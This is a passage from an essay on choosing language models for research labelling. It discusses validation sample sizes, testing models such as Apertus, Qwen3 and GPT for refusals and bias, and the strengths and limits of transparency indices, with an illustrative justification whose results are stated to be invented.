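To check the second, she labels a sample from each country by hand and subtracts the true share of articles blaming protesters from the share the model labels that way. Comparing error rates would not be enough, because if the model wrongly marks 10 percent of the American articles as blaming protesters and misses blame in 10 percent of the Chinese ones, the error rates are equal but the difference between the countries shifts by 20 percentage points.

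The sample has to be fairly large. If about 10 percent of the labels are wrong and she checks *n* articles per country, the margin of error for the shift is at most about 1.96 × √(0.2/*n*). This is 6 points with 200 articles per country and 3 points with 850. Even with 850, a measured shift of 3 points could really be about 6. She can accept that if she expects the countries to differ by 15 points or more.

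Olmo is weak outside English, so she tests Apertus, a model built for many languages, alongside Qwen3 and GPT. Chinese law gives her a reason to suspect Qwen, but she gives it the same test as the others. Apertus needs testing too, since its training text comes largely from the web, which includes Chinese state media. If only Qwen met the minimum, she should use it and explain why. If no model did, she would have to label more articles by hand or leave a country out.

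### A sample justification

Her paper might include this statement, in which the results are invented:

> We labelled the articles with Apertus-70B-2509 (Swiss AI Initiative), running the downloaded weights on our own machines. Before testing any models, we decided that a model must refuse no more than 1 percent of the articles from each country and shift the difference between countries by no more than 3 percentage points. We tested each model on 850 hand-labelled articles per country, in their original languages. Apertus and GPT met both requirements, but we could not keep a fixed copy of GPT. Qwen3-32B refused 4 percent of the mainland Chinese articles. We tested for refusals partly because Chinese law requires Qwen's developer to restrict political content, but we applied the same test to every model. Repeating the analysis with Qwen3-32B left our main finding unchanged. We have published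 our prompts, labels and results for all three models, and will post corrections and replies to objections alongside them.

A reader who disagrees with the choice can now dispute the threshold, relabel the articles or run Qwen again. The study of boxes needs only two or three sentences, because fewer criteria apply to it.

### Objections to the criteria

The criteria on censorship duties and courts partly track nationality. Every large Chinese developer that serves the public has the same duty to censor and faces the same courts, so these criteria will usually give the same answer for the whole country. Unlike a rule about nationality, however, they allow for exemptions and would give a different answer if the law changed. They would also count against an American developer if Congress passed a similar law and the courts upheld it.

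The disclosure criteria do not follow nationality, since YuLan-Mini and Qwen are both Chinese but differ widely in how much they disclose. The people who apply the criteria do not always favour their own side either. The European index's team criticised the French company Mistral for releasing weights without data, and praised Apertus as a better example. The governance criteria are most likely to become a disguised test of nationality when a laboratory applies them to a task that the developer's governance cannot affect. The second step of the procedure is meant to prevent this.

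Western institutions wrote most of these criteria. The transparency index comes from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and the other three standards come from an American non-profit, a Dutch university and the European Union. Those institutions' concerns affect what the standards measure. The EU summary, for instance, is largely about copyright and personal data, while someone in Nairobi might care more about whether a model can handle Swahili.

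Language can also cause mistakes. A Chinese-speaking member of the index team read Alibaba's and DeepSeek's untranslated documents, but an AI agent still found relevant information that Wan and colleagues had missed on 16 of Alibaba's 100 indicators. They had missed information on 8 to 17 indicators for each company they checked this way, so the problem was not confined to Chinese companies.

American companies score slightly higher on average, but they also have the two lowest scores. More reviewers from other countries would help, as would a right of reply for users and the people a model describes. The index already gives companies this right, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average during the reply stage in 2025.

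Companies can gain points on the transparency index by box-ticking. For example, a company gets a point for disclosing that it has no policy to protect whistleblowers. This makes sense as a measure of candour, but someone who sees only the total could mistake it for a measure of good conduct. The same company can also do well on one index and poorly on the other. IBM has the highest score ever on the transparency index, but its Granite model is below the middle of the European one, which gives more credit for releasing the data and code themselves.

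Asking more questions won't necessarily help a laboratory choose a model. Blankvoort and colleagues propose 242 measures for judging the EU summaries, partly to catch developers who fill in the form vaguely or in bad faith. These measures would help officials, but a laboratory would do better to pick the few facts its study needs and verify them directly.

**Strict minimums may leave only weaker models.** If every study required public training data, researchers could use none of the 16 releases that Mozilla examined. Participants at a 2026 workshop on open-source law noted that fully open models are still few and not yet seen as among the most capable (EOLE, *Open source in the AI age*, 2026). In September 2026, the top four models in the ranking that Mozilla used were closed and the next four were open-weight.

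A weak model can distort a study as badly as a censored one, so the minimum criteria should include ability. The political scientist should reject Apertus if it cannot read Chinese newspapers accurately, however good its documentation is. When the best model for a task is closed, a research group can explore with it and then confirm the main result with an open one. If no open model can do the task, the group can still publish what the closed model did on a given date, without claiming to know why it did so or whether it would do so again.
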